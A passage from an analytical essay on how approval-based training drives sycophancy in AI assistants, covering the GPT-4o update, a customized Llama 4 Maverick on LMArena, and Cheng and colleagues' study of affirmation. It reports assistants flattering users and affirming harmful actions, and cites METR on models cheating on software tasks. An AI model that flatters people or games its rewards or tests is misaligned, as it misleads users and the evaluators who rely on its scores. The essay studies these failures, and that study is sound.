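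The second reading is unfairly hard to refute, because no finite set of tests can rule out a shortcut where nobody has measured. To count as an explanation, it has to predict where the shortcut will appear. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to such a prediction. Its edits to untrained answers showed that naming things raised the reward a lot and omitting the key advice lowered it only a little, and the trained model wrote long answers that buried the key advice. Lamparth and colleagues had reason to expect more confidence, and found some, but they had no reason to expect so many wrong answers.

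Differences in how the remedies change the reward help explain the results. A length penalty reduces the reward for one cue but gives the model no information about which answers are right. A rubric adds information, but a weighted sum lets the model get most of the reward without using the part that matters. Hindsight and unit tests make the reward depend on a fact that the model's wording cannot change, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted or whether the program runs correctly. So far, this dependence is the best predictor of principled skill, but the evidence comes from a few experiments with small models.

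There are more facts of this kind for some competences than for others. Crime figures from comparable towns would let a rater see that the uncritical review of the library essay is wrong, even if it is warmly written. They would not help the rater decide how blunt a review should be with a proud author, or whether the essay is fair to the town's teenagers.

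## What deployed assistants show

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, and some used simulated users. Companies make similar changes to assistants that hundreds of millions of people use, and sometimes the results become public. These cases show which problems a developer's checks miss and how people respond to an assistant outside an experiment. They are weaker evidence about causes, because outsiders seldom know exactly what changed.

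### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, new memory handling and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's reinforcement learning already used several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not identify that signal in the post.

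Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the bias towards agreement would be strongest when the person rating a response also wrote the prompt, as with a thumbs-up. What happened to GPT-4o fits their conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed other things at the same time.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, choices between answers and usage. The release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it, and later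 called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem because it measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded. Either a better assistant or a more flattering one could have earned more thumbs-ups. The expert testers had a standard other than approval because they knew the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Their impressions were vague but roughly right.

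OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI could not establish

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A second post a few days later gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have contributed to the problem. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so in general. Neither post includes the rate of sycophancy before and after the update, or results from a version trained without the new signal.

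Harmless-looking changes can plausibly add up. In an invented example, 30% of a starting model's answers endorse a user's mistake, and the reward for endorsing it is 0.1 lower than the reward for correcting it. At β = 20, training reduces the share of endorsements to 5%. Suppose each of three changes raises the reward for endorsing the mistake by 0.04 relative to the reward for correcting it. Any one of them alone would make the share 11%, but all three together would make it 39%. A developer who tested the changes separately would see a small problem at most, and only if they measured endorsement.

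OpenAI could find out which changes mattered by training a version with each combination of them and giving every version the same test for sycophancy. Three changes would require eight versions. The results would also show whether user ratings are harmful on their own or only alongside other changes. The ratings are useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer.

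OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to consider blocking launches over hallucination, deception or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

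In its first post, OpenAI had also said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but the experiment with hindsight ratings suggests that it could be a better signal than an immediate rating, as long as users find out how the advice turned out. The person who wrote the library essay might be pleased with an uncritical review for months if no reader asks about other towns. A choice of personalities would help people who dislike a gushing tone, but it wouldn't make the assistant's verdicts more accurate.

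### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Also in April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second in user votes on LMArena. But as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports, Meta released a different version to the public. That version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena called the high-ranking entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta's announcement, also quoted by Willison, had mentioned an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417. The rules did not specifically forbid customized models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder notes that the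 experimental version consistently wrote longer answers in these contests, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

LMArena already had a way to adjust its rankings for some of these features, which its organizers introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Style control adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + effect of the difference in style

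Suppose A wins 64% of its contests with B, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.58. If 0.30 of that comes from A's longer, more heavily formatted answers, the remaining 0.28 means A would win 57% of the time if it wrote in the same style as B. With this adjustment, called style control, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth.

Length and formatting therefore explain only part of the difference in rank between second and 32nd place. The gap in quality was probably smaller than the ranks suggest, since many models had nearly equal scores. The experimental version may also have been better at conversation in ways users have good reason to value, or it may have benefited from cues that style control doesn't adjust for.

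Arena, as the site is now called, later examined two such cues, emojis and emotional tone. A language model classified the tone of each answer, with instructions to ignore whether the content itself was positive or negative. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost slightly more often than not even to very negative answers, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to mock them. Adjusting for tone and emojis as well as layout lowered the experimental Maverick's rank and raised Claude 3.7's.

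Arena acknowledges that this analysis is observational. Enthusiastic answers may also be better in other ways, in which case adjusting for style also removes some real quality, as it might for the DPO answer in Lambert's example.

The released Maverick did much better on tests with known answers than in the Arena vote. According to The Decoder, it scored 50 on an index of seven standard tests, level with GPT-4o and three points behind the leader. The index was an incomplete measure of ability too, since the model did badly on questions about very long stories. Still, a model can evidently do well on standard tests without winning many votes. Anyone who read the Arena score as a measure of general ability would have overestimated the experimental version or underestimated the released one.

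### Selecting a model by its votes

A developer can make an assistant more appealing without further training by testing several versions and publishing the one voters like best. This is best-of-N selection applied to models instead of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. The lead authors work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard, and they say their experience as entrants prompted the study.

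Part of the benefit of selection is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 21 points. If 27 identical versions had similar margins, the highest score would be roughly 20 points too high on average. Further votes on the published model would tend to correct that error, but not a real advantage in pleasing voters. If the versions differed in flattery or formatting, selection could therefore favour those traits permanently.

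The same paper tests whether training on Arena data brings broader improvements. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model, each on a different mixture of data.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. A GPT-4o model judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. The result shows that a model can improve greatly on a preference test while its academic knowledge stays the same. The models may still have learned more than style, because answering the kinds of questions that Arena users ask is also a skill, and a multiple-choice test like MMLU might not detect it. The result also does not isolate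 the effect of approval, since the models learned by supervised fine-tuning.

Reward hacking is the parallel problem for rewards based on completing tasks. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure. The estimate rises to more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

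### How often assistants affirm people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, provides more systematic evidence about deployed assistants. It first measures how often 11 models affirm what a user has done or plans to do. Four of the models are from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven are open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

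The researchers used three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature. A language model classified each reply. The score is the number of replies that explicitly affirm the action, divided by the number that either affirm it or decline to.

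On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because 49 is the average of the paper's figures for three sets of cases. For the advice questions, the paper reports a gap of 48% and labels it as the difference from a human rate of 39%, which would put the models at about 87%. The models affirmed the Reddit posters in 51% of cases, where the human rate was zero by design, and the harmful actions in 47%.

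These rates cover only replies that took a clear position. For the typical model, those were 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies to harmful statements. The 47% rate for harmful actions therefore means that the model explicitly affirmed only about a tenth of all the harmful statements. Some of the excluded replies may have encouraged the user less directly.

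The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to assistants in late 2026. Dubois and colleagues had already found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, though on a different kind of prompt.

### What affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four conflicts from Reddit. Reddit users had blamed the poster in each conflict, while GPT-4o had affirmed the poster's actions. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed those actions or disapproved of them. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved.

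Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been, how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and what they thought of the adviser. The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
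| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the experiment with real conflicts, affirmation increased participants' conviction by 25% and reduced their willingness to repair by 10%. Participants also had more trust in the affirming adviser's ability and integrity. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of their messages to the other person after disapproval, compared with 50% after affirmation.

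One experiment also compared replies in a warm, human-like tone with replies in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on conviction or willingness to repair. The estimates for affirmation have a margin of about 0.3 points, so the experiment could have missed a tone effect of that size, but such an effect would still be much smaller than that of the verdict. Wording the library review neutrally would therefore probably do little to protect the author from unwarranted praise.

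Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. That training allowed the verdict to change along with the tone, whereas Cheng and colleagues changed only the tone and kept the verdict the same. Together, the results suggest that warmth does harm mainly when it changes what the assistant tells people.

Participants rated a reply lower for quality and trust when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it changed their judgement about as much in both cases. Replies had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the affirming chatbot as fair or honest.

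The experiments lacked a neutral condition because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from approval making people more certain and how much from disapproval making them less certain. The researchers also measured the effects of only a single interaction, and participants reported what they intended to do, not what they later did.

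In the experiment with real conflicts, some of the 800 people were probably in the right, and affirming them would not have been sycophantic. Each version of the chatbot had instructions to take one side whatever the facts, so neither gave principled advice. An adviser that judged each conflict on its merits would have supported some users and challenged others. The two experiments with imagined conflicts avoid much of this difficulty, because the Reddit community's verdict provides an independent, if imperfect, standard.

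The higher ratings are the most important result for approval-based training. If a developer used ratings like these as rewards, affirming replies would tend to earn more reward even when the community thought the user was wrong. This goes further than Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions, in which outsiders judged a factual claim, because some of the raters here had a personal stake in the verdict. But Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so they did not measure how much they would change its behavior.

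### Causes, drift and selective attention

None of these cases establishes that approval-based training caused the behaviour. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* says the released Llama 4 models went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and then DPO, but that does not explain how the experimental version differed. Meta might have trained it further on human preferences, given it a different system prompt or chosen it from the private versions. A different system prompt would have changed its performance on the Arena without changing its competence.

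The 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' study differ in size, data and every stage of training, and none is a base model. Evidence from open models suggests that much of the tendency to validate people when giving advice appears during supervised fine-tuning. The study therefore can't establish how much preference training contributed to the finished models' high rates of affirmation.

Publicized incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. People noticed the GPT-4o update because its behaviour changed within days and flattery is easy to see. In the invented example above, the share of endorsements rose from 5% to 39% at once. If the same change in log-odds were spread evenly over five updates, no single update would raise the share by more than 11 percentage points. An increase in convincing factual errors might attract even less attention, since users who believe an answer have no reason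 to complain. Improvements rarely cause incidents, so a list of incidents would omit cases where user ratings made an assistant more accurate.

Researchers could detect gradual changes by giving the same prompts to every version of an assistant, much as they do with the checkpoints of open models. For a commercial assistant, they would first need to know when the version changes. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle.
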